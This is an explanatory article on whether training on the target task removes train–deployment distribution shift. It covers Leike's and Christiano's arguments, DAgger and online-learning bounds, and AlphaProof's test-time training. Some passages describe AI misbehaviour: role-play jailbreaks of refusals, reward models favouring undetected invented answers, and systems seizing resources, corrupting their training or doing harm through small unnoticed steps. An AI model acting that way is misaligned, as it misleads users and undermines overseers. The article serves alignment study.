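# Can developers avoid train–deployment distribution shift by training on the target task?

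## What is train–deployment distribution shift, and how could training on the target task remove it?

Developers train a machine-learning system on examples, test it, and then release it. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations the system encounters in training and those it encounters after release. Statisticians studied the problem long before anyone connected it with AI safety. It matters for safety because a system can behave well throughout training and testing but badly after release, so developers may get no warning from their tests.

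One simple proposed remedy is to train the system on the target task, meaning the task it will perform once deployed, with the inputs it will receive then. Developers can do this wherever somebody can judge the outputs. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued for this in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022).

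### What a test score covers

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers customers' support questions. Call an incoming question $x$, and treat the stream of questions as random draws from a probability distribution $P$, in which common questions have a high probability and odd ones a low probability. For a system with a wider job, $x$ can be a whole task and $P$ a distribution over tasks. The assistant $f$ produces a reply, which is right or wrong. Its true error rate on $P$ is the chance that it gets a fresh draw wrong:

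$$\epsilon_P(f) = \Pr_{x \sim P}[\,f(x)\ \text{is wrong}\,]$$

Developers can't observe this error rate directly, because it covers every question that might arrive, but they can estimate it by keeping $n$ questions from the same stream out of training and measuring the error rate on those. Raschka's lecture *Model Evaluation 2* notes that this estimate is unbiased, provided that the model and the test questions are chosen independently. Hoeffding's inequality, which 1Cademy's *Finite Sample Bounds for Test Error via Hoeffding's Inequality* gives in its standard form, implies that the chance of the estimate being off by $t$ or more in a given direction is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. With 1,000 held-back questions, the chance that the true error rate is at least five percentage points worse than the measured one is at most $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%.

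This calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or inner workings, so developers can rely on it for systems they barely understand. But it requires every draw to come from $P$, so even a perfect score on $P$ puts no limit on the error rate under a different distribution $Q$. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the pictures of cats and dogs stay the same, but from tomorrow every "cat" counts as a dog. No method that looks only at the pictures could detect the change. Learning a classifier that works on both distributions is impossible without some assumption that links them.

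Systems sometimes behave as intended on inputs unlike their training data. In Filan's 2023 interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, could follow them in other languages even though its fine-tuning data were almost all English, though it sometimes answered a German request for a summary in English. ChatGPT's refusals of harmful requests carried over much less well, and users could get around them by setting up a role-play. Leike did not know why instruction-following generalised better than refusal, and he doubted that anyone did. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested methods designed to handle distribution shift on shifts from real applications, and the methods did not close the gap in accuracy.

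### How the task can change

The company trains its assistant on two years of support tickets and releases it. Customers used to write long emails, but now they type half-sentences into a chat window, and many of them ask about a router that went on sale last month. The mix of questions has changed, although the right answer to any particular question has not. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x)$ while $P(y \mid x)$ stays fixed, where $x$ is the question and $y$ is the right answer.

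Then the company cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30. A customer asks the same question as before, "Can I return a router I bought six weeks ago?", but the right answer has changed from yes to no. This is concept shift, a change in the relation between input and right answer, written as $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(y \mid x)$. Terminology varies a lot between authors, and the survey *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) builds a taxonomy to organize it.

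Developers can correct for covariate shift by giving each old ticket a weight, $P_{\text{deploy}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that questions which have become more common count for more. They need only a sample of the new questions, without answers. But the method fails for questions that have no examples in the old data, such as those about the new router, because the weight there would be infinite. Dive into Deep Learning describes a real startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. The two groups differed so much in age, hormone levels and diet that a classifier could separate them almost perfectly, and reweighting could hardly have corrected for that.

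Concept shift is harder to fix, because reweighting old tickets leaves their outdated answers in place. The textbook advises collecting new labels and retraining after an abrupt change; after a gradual one, a few more training steps on new data may be enough. In both cases, developers want current inputs paired with current judgements of what a good answer is.

### Training by trial and by human judgement

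An assistant that learns from old tickets copies what human agents wrote, whereas reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The developers treat the system as a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Each time the policy tries something, it receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. After many rounds the average reward rises. Because the policy learns from its own attempts (called on-policy data if the current version produced them), training covers the situations that its own behaviour brings about. The policy also learns any other behaviour that the reward function scores highly, including behaviour the developers didn't intend to reward.

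No formula computes the quality of a support reply, so people have to supply the reward. In the simplest version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Leike described it to Filan, a person judges whether what the system did is good, and that judgment is the training signal. In practice, people often compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, on those comparisons to score everything that nobody has time to read. The reward model can fail in its own ways. According to Leike's 2022 essay, InstructGPT, an early example, used roughly 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, few enough that people could have judged every episode by hand.

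All of this is more attractive if judging an output takes less skill and effort than producing it, as is often the case. A football crowd can see who is winning without being able to play, and shoppers compare phones they could never build. Most computer scientists believe a formal version of this claim, the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Leike also cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to write and perhaps 12 hours to review, yet separate reviewing committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by rejecting the same ones.

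There are also exceptions, and Leike gives several. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether the pills contain what the label lists, and the market fills up with bad ones. If a program might contain a deliberately hidden flaw and the reviewer can't safely run it, rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding the flaw. A support supervisor can check a quoted refund period in seconds, but will find it much harder to tell from the transcript whether a suggested repair will last a month. Even when a judge finds a task far easier than the system does, the judge can still get it wrong too often to be a good teacher.

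### The proposal as a chain

The argument for training on the target task has four links:

1. People, perhaps with help from other software, can evaluate the system's outputs on the target task.
2. Their evaluations provide a training signal.
3. Training on that signal, with real inputs, makes training and deployment the same task.
4. So good behaviour does not have to generalise to a new task.

Leike states this most directly in *What is inner alignment?*, where he discusses an experiment that shows the purpose of the chain. Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow gem in a series of mazes. When they then offered it a choice between a red gem and a yellow star, it consistently went for the star. The policy could still navigate well, but it went to the wrong object. Calling this a mistake is a little unfair, because its training didn't show whether colour or shape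 mattered. Leike answers that developers need not foresee such cases. If they have a reward they can trust in the new mazes, they can score what the policy does there and retrain it.

Training on the target task, if taken seriously, removes the line between training and deployment. Leike's 2022 essay argues that, in the long run, developers should keep evaluating and supervising systems after release, so that every output has some chance of being reviewed. It describes relying mainly on generalisation without such checks as "flying blind".

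The staff have to choose conversations for review at random. If the support company handles 20,000 conversations a month and its staff grade a random 5% of them, the 1,000 graded conversations are a fair sample. The bound from the beginning then applies, and the chance that the true error rate is five percentage points worse than the graded one is at most 0.7%. The staff must grade the conversations before the developers train on them, or the independence is lost. If they grade only the conversations that drew complaints, the sample is no longer fair, and they will miss replies that are polite and confident but wrong.

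Under the fourth link, the assistant must still generalise from the 1,000 graded conversations to the 19,000 others. The developers avoid only generalisation to a different distribution. They still rely on generalisation within the same distribution, which statisticians call i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") and which a test score covers. This assurance concerns only average performance, so it suits what Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, calls low-stakes settings, where no small number of decisions can do much harm.

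Leike says this approach requires reliable evaluation, a way to detect that the distribution has changed and, in high-stakes settings, a way to keep the policy out of unsafe states until retraining has caught up. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect serious problems from handing alignment research to AI agents, but they consider the shift from training to deployment one of the lesser worries because developers can narrow the gap by continuing to train on deployment data.

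### What has to match

"The same task" hides several conditions. Write $x$ for the customer's opening message, $\tau$ for the whole conversation that follows when policy $\pi$ does the replying, and $V(\tau)$ for how good that conversation really was. What the company cares about is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{deploy}}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,V(\tau)\,]$$

Training can use a substitute for each item on the right: different opening messages, conversations led by a different policy, and an evaluator's score $\hat V$ instead of the true quality. The chain holds only to the extent that all three substitutes match what they replace.

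The obvious part of the shift is in the inputs. The chat window and the new router make old tickets unrepresentative of current messages. Training on a random sample of this week's messages mostly fixes that, though the sample is always a little out of date by the time the retrained assistant goes live.

The system's own actions also lead to new situations. In the old tickets, a human agent had usually asked a sensible first question, so the customer's second message was a sensible reply. If the assistant misreads the opening message, the second message is from an annoyed customer correcting a machine, which never happens in the old tickets. Fresh opening messages alone won't supply such examples, so the assistant has to hold the conversations itself. Customers also adapt over time. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a hypothetical lender that finds that borrowers in Oxford shoes repay more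 often than borrowers in sneakers and starts lending accordingly. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords without having become more creditworthy. *What is inner alignment?* treats the same effect as a hazard for retraining, since a policy can change its surroundings faster than developers update the reward model.

The third thing to match is the evaluator's accuracy on the outputs the system is producing now. Suppose the company's supervisors are good at catching human agents' mistakes, such as rudeness and skipped steps. The assistant is never rude, but it occasionally invents a warranty clause in a well-written reply, and supervisors who have never had to look for invented clauses will approve it. Because such replies score well, training makes them more common. Bowkis and colleagues describe this pressure in AI-written research, where the errors that survive training on human approval are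 the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. A forum post, *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, argues further that trainers may not recognise what well-aligned behaviour looks like even on the training distribution, and so select for the wrong thing from the start.

A mismatch in the evaluator is harder to notice than the other two. A test on real inputs will reveal a mismatch in the inputs, but it won't reveal that the supervisors are wrong, because the same supervisors grade the test.

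### Generalising from easy tasks to hard ones

Researchers also use "generalisation" for a different problem, in which people can supervise the easy cases of a task but not the hard ones. If the company's staff can grade any reply about billing but can't work out what caused a customer's very rare crash, the developers might train the assistant on billing and hope that it will also be right about the crash. They can't train it on the target task, because the company can collect crash questions but can't grade the answers. Questions about the new router were merely missing from the old data, and the company could collect them and grade the answers. In a footnote to *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* (2023), Leike calls generalisation from training to deployment "quite different" from weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model learns from a less accurate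 supervisor, though he adds that similar techniques could apply.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the shift from a training proxy to the true task from the shift between training and deployment. Their example of a true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Their proxy, a related task that is easier to train for, is predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations. Skill at the proxy has to carry over to the true task, and separately, skill at both has to carry over to deployment. Continued training on deployment data helps with the shift to deployment, but it can't show that the proxy was a good one, because nobody can reliably score the true task.

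Leike told Filan that he originally planned to rely only on i.i.d. generalisation, because neural networks are not very good at other kinds and researchers understand them poorly. By 2023 his team was also studying generalisation from easy to hard problems, by splitting datasets into problems that a small model got right and problems that it didn't. He hoped to use the results as a cross-check on other methods. Trusting the results on tasks that nobody can evaluate would still be what his 2023 essay calls a "leap of faith", and he said that he was not a fan of taking it.

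## When does the argument hold in theory?

An assistant trained only to imitate old tickets can make mistakes that lead to conversations unlike any in those tickets. Learning theorists have worked out how much this can hurt its performance, and how much it helps to train the assistant on its own conversations. Christiano's argument about low-stakes settings draws on a related theory, in which the learner never stops training and the inputs can change for any reason.

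### How copying errors compound

In imitation learning, developers train a policy to do what an expert does. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Write $C(\pi)$ for the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ does the task, and $C(\pi^*)$ for the expert's. The developers check how often the policy disagrees with the expert in situations the expert got into, and find an average rate of $\epsilon$ per step. If the steps were separate questions on a form, the policy would make about $\epsilon T$ mistakes. But its actions affect what it sees next, and Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost can therefore grow with the square of the number of steps:

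$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + \epsilon T^2$$

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$. The error rate is an average over the steps, so in the worst case all of the error falls on the first step, where the policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon T = 0.1$. The expert never made that mistake, so no demonstration shows how to recover from it, and the policy may incur the full cost of 1 at each of the 100 steps. The expected extra cost is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$, compared with 0.1 for 100 separate questions, although the developers would measure 99.9% agreement with the expert in both cases.

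Errors spread evenly over the task can do almost as much damage as the errors in that contrived example. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a formula by Kääriäinen for a model that predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs. The formula applies to a model that should keep repeating one of two symbols but has a 0.1% chance at each step of switching to the other. After a switch, every output is wrong until the model switches back. Over 100 steps, the formula gives an average of 4.7 wrong outputs.

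### Getting the expert to label the learner's situations

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects the missing demonstrations:

1. The expert does the task, and the developers record each situation together with the expert's action.
2. The developers train a policy to match those records.
3. The new policy does the task, mistakes included, and the developers record the situations it reaches.
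4. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken.
5. The developers add the labelled situations to all the earlier records and train a new policy on the whole collection.
6. They repeat steps 3 to 5 for a number of rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can also take over some steps in the early rounds, because the first policies make many mistakes and reach situations that later ones never will. At the support company, a human agent would read a conversation in which the assistant misread the opening message, and write the reply they would have sent to the annoyed customer.

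For a policy that disagrees with the expert at rate $\epsilon$ in the situations *it* reaches, the bound becomes

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi^*) + u\,\epsilon\,T$$

where $u$ is the most that a single deviation can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The proof replaces the policy with the expert one step at a time, starting from the last step. Each replacement changes a single action. It matters only if the two disagree, which happens with average probability $\epsilon$, and then it changes the cost by at most $u$. There are $T$ replacements, so the total is at most $u \epsilon T$.

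With the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most $0.1u$. If an apology and a sensible question repair a misunderstanding within two messages, $u$ is about 2 and the bound is about 0.2, compared with 10 for plain imitation. But if the first mistake ruins everything that follows, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is 10 again. DAgger works by teaching the policy to recover, so it doesn't help on tasks where recovery is impossible.

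The comparison of 10 with 0.2 also slightly favors DAgger, because it assumes the same $\epsilon$ for both methods. Conversations with annoyed customers may be harder to handle than those in the old tickets, in which case the policy will match the expert less often on them, however many labels it gets. DAgger also needs many rounds, and the number grows roughly in proportion to $uT$ even when each round supplies unlimited data.

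Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off a floating track. A human expert steered, and a simple linear controller learned from the images. Training on more of the human's laps did not improve the controller, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger collected one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds the controller no longer fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, and the imitator often got stuck against obstacles. Methods that collected data from the learner's own play fixed this, because the learner got stuck during training and the expert's labels showed how to get free.

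Later work has weakened the case against plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied imitation with the log loss, which penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and the learner can represent a single policy that matches the expert at every step, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy grows with $T$, not $T^2$. Interactive methods such as DAgger can't improve on this without further assumptions. If the expert's actions vary at random, the number can still grow with $T^2$. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a walking simulation and an Atari game, and the gap between the imitators and the expert, relative to the total reward, did not grow with the length of the task.

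So the quadratic bound applies to a particular way of training and analysing imitators, not to imitation in general. Still, a support assistant will often fail the second condition. Human agents check account records and ask colleagues, and if the assistant can't see what they saw, no setting of its weights will reproduce their replies. Foster and colleagues also expect interactive methods to have practical benefits that the theory does not yet capture.

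### Learning without a fixed distribution

DAgger deals with situations that the learner brings about, in an environment that otherwise stays the same. Customers and products change as well, and for this the relevant theory is online learning. In each round $t$ the learner picks a setting $\theta_t$ (for a neural network, its weights), suffers a loss $f_t(\theta_t)$, and updates. Its regret is the difference between its total loss and that of the best single setting, chosen with hindsight:

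$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta_t) - \min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(\theta)$$

The simplest algorithm is online gradient descent. After each round, it moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction that would have reduced that round's loss. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) proves that its regret is at most $\tfrac{3}{2}GD\sqrt{T}$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two allowed settings and $G$ is the steepest slope any loss can have. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

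The proof is short, and it shows which assumption does the work. The losses have to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that the slope at the current setting $\theta_t$ also limits how much better the best setting $\theta^*$ can be. Writing $\nabla_t$ for the slope of $f_t$ at $\theta_t$,

$$f_t(\theta_t) - f_t(\theta^*) \le \nabla_t \cdot (\theta_t - \theta^*)$$

A step of size $\eta$ changes the squared distance to $\theta^*$ by

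$$\|\theta_{t+1} - \theta^*\|^2 - \|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le -2\eta\,\nabla_t \cdot (\theta_t - \theta^*) + \eta^2 G^2$$

So whenever the learner does much worse than $\theta^*$, its next step takes it closer to $\theta^*$. The distance starts at no more than $D$ and can't fall below zero, which limits how often this can happen. Adding up all the rounds gives a regret of at most $D^2/2\eta + \eta G^2 T/2$, and the choice $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$ turns this into $GD\sqrt{T}$. (The textbook shrinks the step size as it goes, so that nobody has to know $T$ in advance. This accounts for the extra factor of $\tfrac{3}{2}$.)

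The proof holds even if the losses don't come from a fixed distribution $P$. They can change in any way from one round to the next, and an adversary could even choose them. This guarantee is much stronger than the one a test score provides, which covers only fresh draws from the distribution that produced the test.

Regret compares the assistant only with the best *single* setting, which may itself do badly. Suppose the cut in the refund period comes halfway through, and the assistant's input contains neither the date nor the current policy. Any fixed assistant then gets half of the questions about six-week-old routers wrong, and an assistant with zero regret could do equally badly.

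### Christiano's low-stakes argument

In 2021 Christiano used this theory to separate two problems that alignment researchers often treat as one. The first is finding an objective that scores decisions correctly. The second is ensuring that a system trained on a good objective still behaves well in situations missing from its training. He argued that the second problem mostly disappears in low-stakes settings, where only average behaviour over a long period matters.

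In his set-up, a system receives inputs $x_1, \dots, x_T$ over time and produces outputs $y_1, \dots, y_T$. He compares it with an aligned model, one of similar ability that makes the decisions its developers would want. Three quantities matter:

- $U_t(y)$ is the expected value of the whole future if the system outputs $y$ at time $t$ and an aligned model makes every decision after that.
- $\rho$ is the largest possible difference between $U_t(y)$ and $U_t(y')$ for any two outputs, and so the most that one decision can cost.
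- $k$ is the latency. Before the system makes decision $t+k$, its developers have time to train it on all the data up to time $t$.

The goal is a total loss, compared with the aligned model, of order $\rho k \sqrt{T}$ at most.

To derive this, write $y_t^*$ for what the aligned model would have output at time $t$. The value $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned decisions from time $t+1$ onwards, so it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. The difference between a fully aligned history and the actual one therefore splits into single decisions:

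$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

The proof of the DAgger bound uses the same trick, with $\rho$ in place of $u$. Each term on the right is the loss from one decision, and online learning can keep the sum of such losses small. If the developers can compute $U_t$, they can train the system by gradient descent on its own outputs. With immediate retraining ($k = 1$), convex losses and a fixed aligned model for comparison, the regret bound gives a total of order $\rho\sqrt{T}$. Christiano expected longer latencies to work in basically the same way and allowed a factor of $k$ for them.

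Constants aside, if $\rho = 1$, $k = 1{,}000$ and $T = 10^8$, the total loss is at most $1{,}000 \times 10^4 = 10^7$, or 0.1 per decision. For a deployment a hundred times as long, with $T = 10^{10}$, it is at most $10^8$, or 0.01 per decision. Mistakes made while adapting therefore matter less as the deployment gets longer.

Suppose that a good decision is worth about 1, so that the shorter deployment is worth $10^8$ in total. If one bad decision can destroy as much value as ten good ones create, then $\rho = 10$ and the bound on the loss is $10^8$, which no longer rules out losing everything. If one decision could destroy the value of the whole deployment, the bound would be $10^{15}$, which is useless. A longer deployment would not help, because a single decision could then destroy more value.

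Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said that under this assumption developers can stop worrying about distribution shift, because they can keep collecting data and retraining, and the system's mistakes in the meantime won't be catastrophic. They also don't need a reward function that is right in every conceivable situation, only one that gives the right incentives on the examples the system trains on. Shah liked that the assumption is about the environment and not the AI system, because this makes it harder to assume the problem away by supposing that the system is well behaved. He did not expect the assumption to hold in practice, but saw it as a way to pick out an easier problem to solve first.

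### An accurate objective

The derivation requires the true values $U_t$, which nobody can compute. Whether a decision was right may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano accepted this and lowered the target to doing as well as the aligned model in expectation, given what people can reasonably believe at the time. He didn't think the lower target changed the basic argument.

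Errors in the objective don't fade with time as adaptation losses do. Suppose that every score is within $b$ of the truth. The measured difference between two outputs can then be wrong by up to $2b$, and the average loss per decision can be as high as

$$\frac{\rho k}{\sqrt{T}} + 2b$$

If $b = 0.05$, the second term is 0.1 and stays there however long the deployment runs. This happens when the supervisors approve invented warranty clauses, and more retraining on their approvals only fits the system more closely to their mistakes. $U_t$ must also include the effect of a reply on later inputs, which a grader who looks at one conversation at a time will miss. For instance, customers might learn which phrasing gets them a refund.

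One reader of Christiano's argument objected that it only moves the problem of generalisation from the system to its evaluators. The evaluators now have to judge new situations correctly at the first attempt, because their scores teach the system how to handle them. This may be fine at the support company, where a supervisor who knows the new router can grade answers about it. It is more of a concern when the new inputs are harder to judge than the old ones. A proposed safety case for debate, a method in which AI systems argue before a human judge, faces the same problem because it relies on the same kind of bound.

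### Latency

After every abrupt change, the system makes up to $k$ decisions before it can use anything it has learned from the change. Developers therefore want to retrain quickly, but they don't have to do so as quickly as Christiano's factor of $k$ suggests. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) reviews known results on delayed feedback, including that the best achievable regret on convex losses with a fixed delay is of order $\sqrt{kT}$ in Christiano's notation, where he has $k\sqrt{T}$.

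A simple scheme achieves this by assigning the decisions to $k$ separate learners in rotation. Each learner receives the feedback on its previous decision before its next turn. Each makes $T/k$ decisions with a regret of order $\rho\sqrt{T/k}$, so together they lose at most about $\rho\sqrt{kT}$. In the example with $k = 1{,}000$ and $T = 10^8$, the scheme reduces the average loss from 0.1 to about 0.003.

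The two formulas give very different figures for the support company. It handles 20,000 conversations a month, so if it retrains weekly, $k$ is roughly 5,000. To bring the average loss down to 0.1 with $\rho = 1$, Christiano's formula requires 2.5 billion conversations, or more than 10,000 years' worth. The tighter formula requires 500,000, or about two years' worth. Both are worst-case figures that leave out the constants, and an assistant that can already write English and answer basic questions about routers should adapt much faster than either figure implies.

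Delay does the most harm when the inputs keep changing. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies the regret if an opponent chooses the losses but only adds to it if they come from a fixed distribution. A company with a settled product line could therefore retrain every few months with little loss in performance, but each week of delay would hurt performance at a company that constantly changes its policies.

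These bounds also assume that the learner is told the slope of the loss, so it knows which way to move. A supervisor who gives a reply three stars out of five supplies only a number. For learners that see only the value of the loss, the bound of Ryabchenko and colleagues contains a term that grows with the number of adjustable parameters and as $T^{3/4}$. Making the corresponding average loss ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many decisions, compared with 100 times as many under the $\sqrt{T}$ bound. Christiano's version avoids this problem in principle, because a system that samples its outputs at random can estimate a slope from their scores, though the estimates may be very noisy.

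### Neural networks are not convex

A neural network's loss has many valleys as a function of its weights, so a downhill step can lead away from the best setting. The first inequality in the proof then fails, and so does the bound. *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (2026) notes that, for non-convex losses in general, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee an average regret that shrinks to zero.

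Christiano knew that his bound did not strictly apply to neural networks. But he argued heuristically that if gradient descent can't find the best weights, this limits the aligned model as much as the unaligned one. He therefore thought a bound of the usual form was plausible relative to the best model that training can actually find. He added that we already need to show, for any satisfactory alignment method, that an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that this is most of what the bound requires. The experiments he knew of broadly agreed with the theory, and he said he would change his mind if new ones didn't.

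*Online Non-Convex Learning* (2019) gives the argument some formal support when losses are non-convex. It assumes that the learner has an oracle, a procedure that can find the best setting for any collection of losses. With this oracle, a randomised method achieves an average regret of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate as in the convex case. So convexity matters largely because it makes good settings easy to find. Retraining a network on all the data so far resembles calling the oracle, and in practice it often finds a very good fit. But nobody can guarantee that it will, and the general problem is computationally hard.

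Results for networks themselves are weaker. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (2025) gives a regret bound that grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ for networks whose units output only a sign, as long as every unit's input stays at least a margin $\gamma$ away from the point where the sign flips. The bound also includes a factor of $1/\gamma$ raised to a power proportional to the number of layers. If that power were equal to the number of layers, ten layers and a margin of 0.1 would multiply the bound by ten billion. For non-convex losses and data that keep changing, *Continuous-time Online Learning via Mean-Field Neural Networks* (2026) argues that one should not expect the average regret to vanish in general, and gives bounds that grow in proportion to time.

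Another reader questioned Christiano's choice to compare the assistant with the best model that training can find. The support company wants to know whether the assistant does better than the human agents it would otherwise keep. An assistant could come close to the best model, and so have low regret, but still do worse than the agents. Christiano's reply is a better argument that online training won't favour unaligned models than that the assistant will do its job well.

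### Does the assumption leave out the danger?

Many of the scenarios that worry alignment researchers are abrupt and irreversible. For example, a system might take control of important resources or corrupt its own training process before anyone can respond. Christiano excludes these scenarios by assuming that if AI systems attempted such a thing, further training would change their behaviour before the damage became permanent. An argument that starts from this assumption gives little reassurance to anyone who doubts it, and no protection against a single decision with a very large $\rho$.

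Christiano answered that low-stakes settings can still be very dangerous. He imagined a world with so many safeguards in its infrastructure and government that any big change has to happen in small pieces, spread over thousands of days. If people in that world didn't understand what their AI systems were doing, the systems could still do enormous harm through many small steps, because nobody would see what was wrong with any of them. In the bound, $\rho$ is small but $b$ is not, and the losses add up for as long as the deployment lasts. This is a good reason to work on the low-stakes problem, as Christiano wanted, but it also means low stakes alone don't make a deployment safe. He divided alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of avoiding catastrophes, and started with low stakes partly because he could define them precisely.

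Even if every assumption holds, the bound limits only the total loss, not when it occurs. In the example with $T = 10^{10}$, the total of $10^8$ allows the system to get 100 million decisions in a row completely wrong after some change, provided that it matches the aligned model the rest of the time. The first customer to ask about the new router still gets an assistant that has not been trained on that question. Continued training on the target task can make average performance good once the system has adapted, but the shift remains until then, and the company has to be able to tolerate the mistakes.

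## How well does it work when answers can be checked exactly?

Developers could prepare an assistant even for the first question about a new router by training it on that question before it answers. They would need a way to score its attempts without already knowing the right answer. A computer program can do this for a mathematical proof, but a support question needs a person to score the attempts.

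Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and its checker rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A system that trains on the problem it has to solve, with Lean scoring its attempts, meets all three conditions for the chain to hold, because the input is the target problem, the attempts are the system's own, and the evaluator doesn't accept invalid proofs.

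### How AlphaProof trains on a single problem

AlphaProof is a theorem-proving system built by Google DeepMind. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess and Go. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system spent weeks before the contest trying to prove or disprove millions of problems. For the hardest problems it also keeps training after it has received the question, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, call test-time reinforcement learning:

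1. A person translates the problem into Lean.
2. The system generates variants of the problem, up to millions of them.
3. It searches for a proof or disproof of each variant by trying out possible steps in Lean.
4. Lean checks the results, and the training algorithm makes the steps in verified proofs more probable.
5. The updated model tries again, until it proves the original problem or runs out of time.

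In a post on a forum for Lean users, Rute (2024) relayed examples of variants from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli. The system might try to prove a statement only for even numbers, only for rational numbers, or only for numbers below some limit. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the system trains only on the target and its variants during this phase, which can last several days.

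The variants are used because a proof either passes or fails. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving the original problem on each attempt. After 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that every score is zero, which gives the training algorithm no information about which steps were promising. If the model can prove the version for even numbers once in 100 attempts, 10,000 attempts yield about 100 proofs to learn from.

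AlphaProof still has to generalise from the variants to the original problem. If it fails to, Lean rejects its attempted proofs and only computing time is wasted, whereas a support assistant that fails to generalise gives a customer a wrong answer.

DeepMind tested AlphaProof, alongside a separate system for geometry, on the problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest one, which only five contestants solved. The geometry system solved the remaining problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. The score reflects the combined effect of weeks of general training, a large search and the practice on variants, so it can't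 show how much the practice contributed.

AlphaProof's test-time training used a lot of compute. *NanoProof* (2026), which presents a prover that needs less, lists AlphaProof's reported compute in TPU-days, where one TPU-day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. The main reinforcement learning run took 80,000 TPU-days, and test-time training took 500 per problem. Training separately on 160 problems would therefore take as much compute as the main run.

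Developers can also use the checker's verdicts to improve general training. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a prover trained by reinforcement learning with Lean. In a light setting, it solved 359 of 660 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Its predecessor solved 331, using 18 days of chip time per problem. By January 2026, a system called Aleph Prover had solved 668 of 672 problems at an average cost of $68, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026). *h1* (2026) now treats the Putnam set mainly as a measure of efficiency, and argues that researchers should report how many problems a system solves at a given budget per problem.

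### Looking for one good answer

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) compared training on a problem with making many attempts at it without training. They trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, separately on each of several research and engineering problems. In each of 50 rounds, their method, TTT-Discover, makes 512 attempts at the problem, scores them and updates the model once, for a total of 25,600 attempts. A run costs about $500. For comparison, they gave the same model 25,600 independent attempts without any training and kept the best.

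The problems are scored on a continuous scale, such as the speed of a program, so the model gets feedback from partial progress and needs no variants. In many attempts, TTT-Discover also tries to improve an earlier solution, which independent attempts can't do. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of training and reusing solutions.

The aim differs from that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which raises the average score. Here a single record-breaking solution is enough, and the other attempts can be terrible. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore train the model to increase

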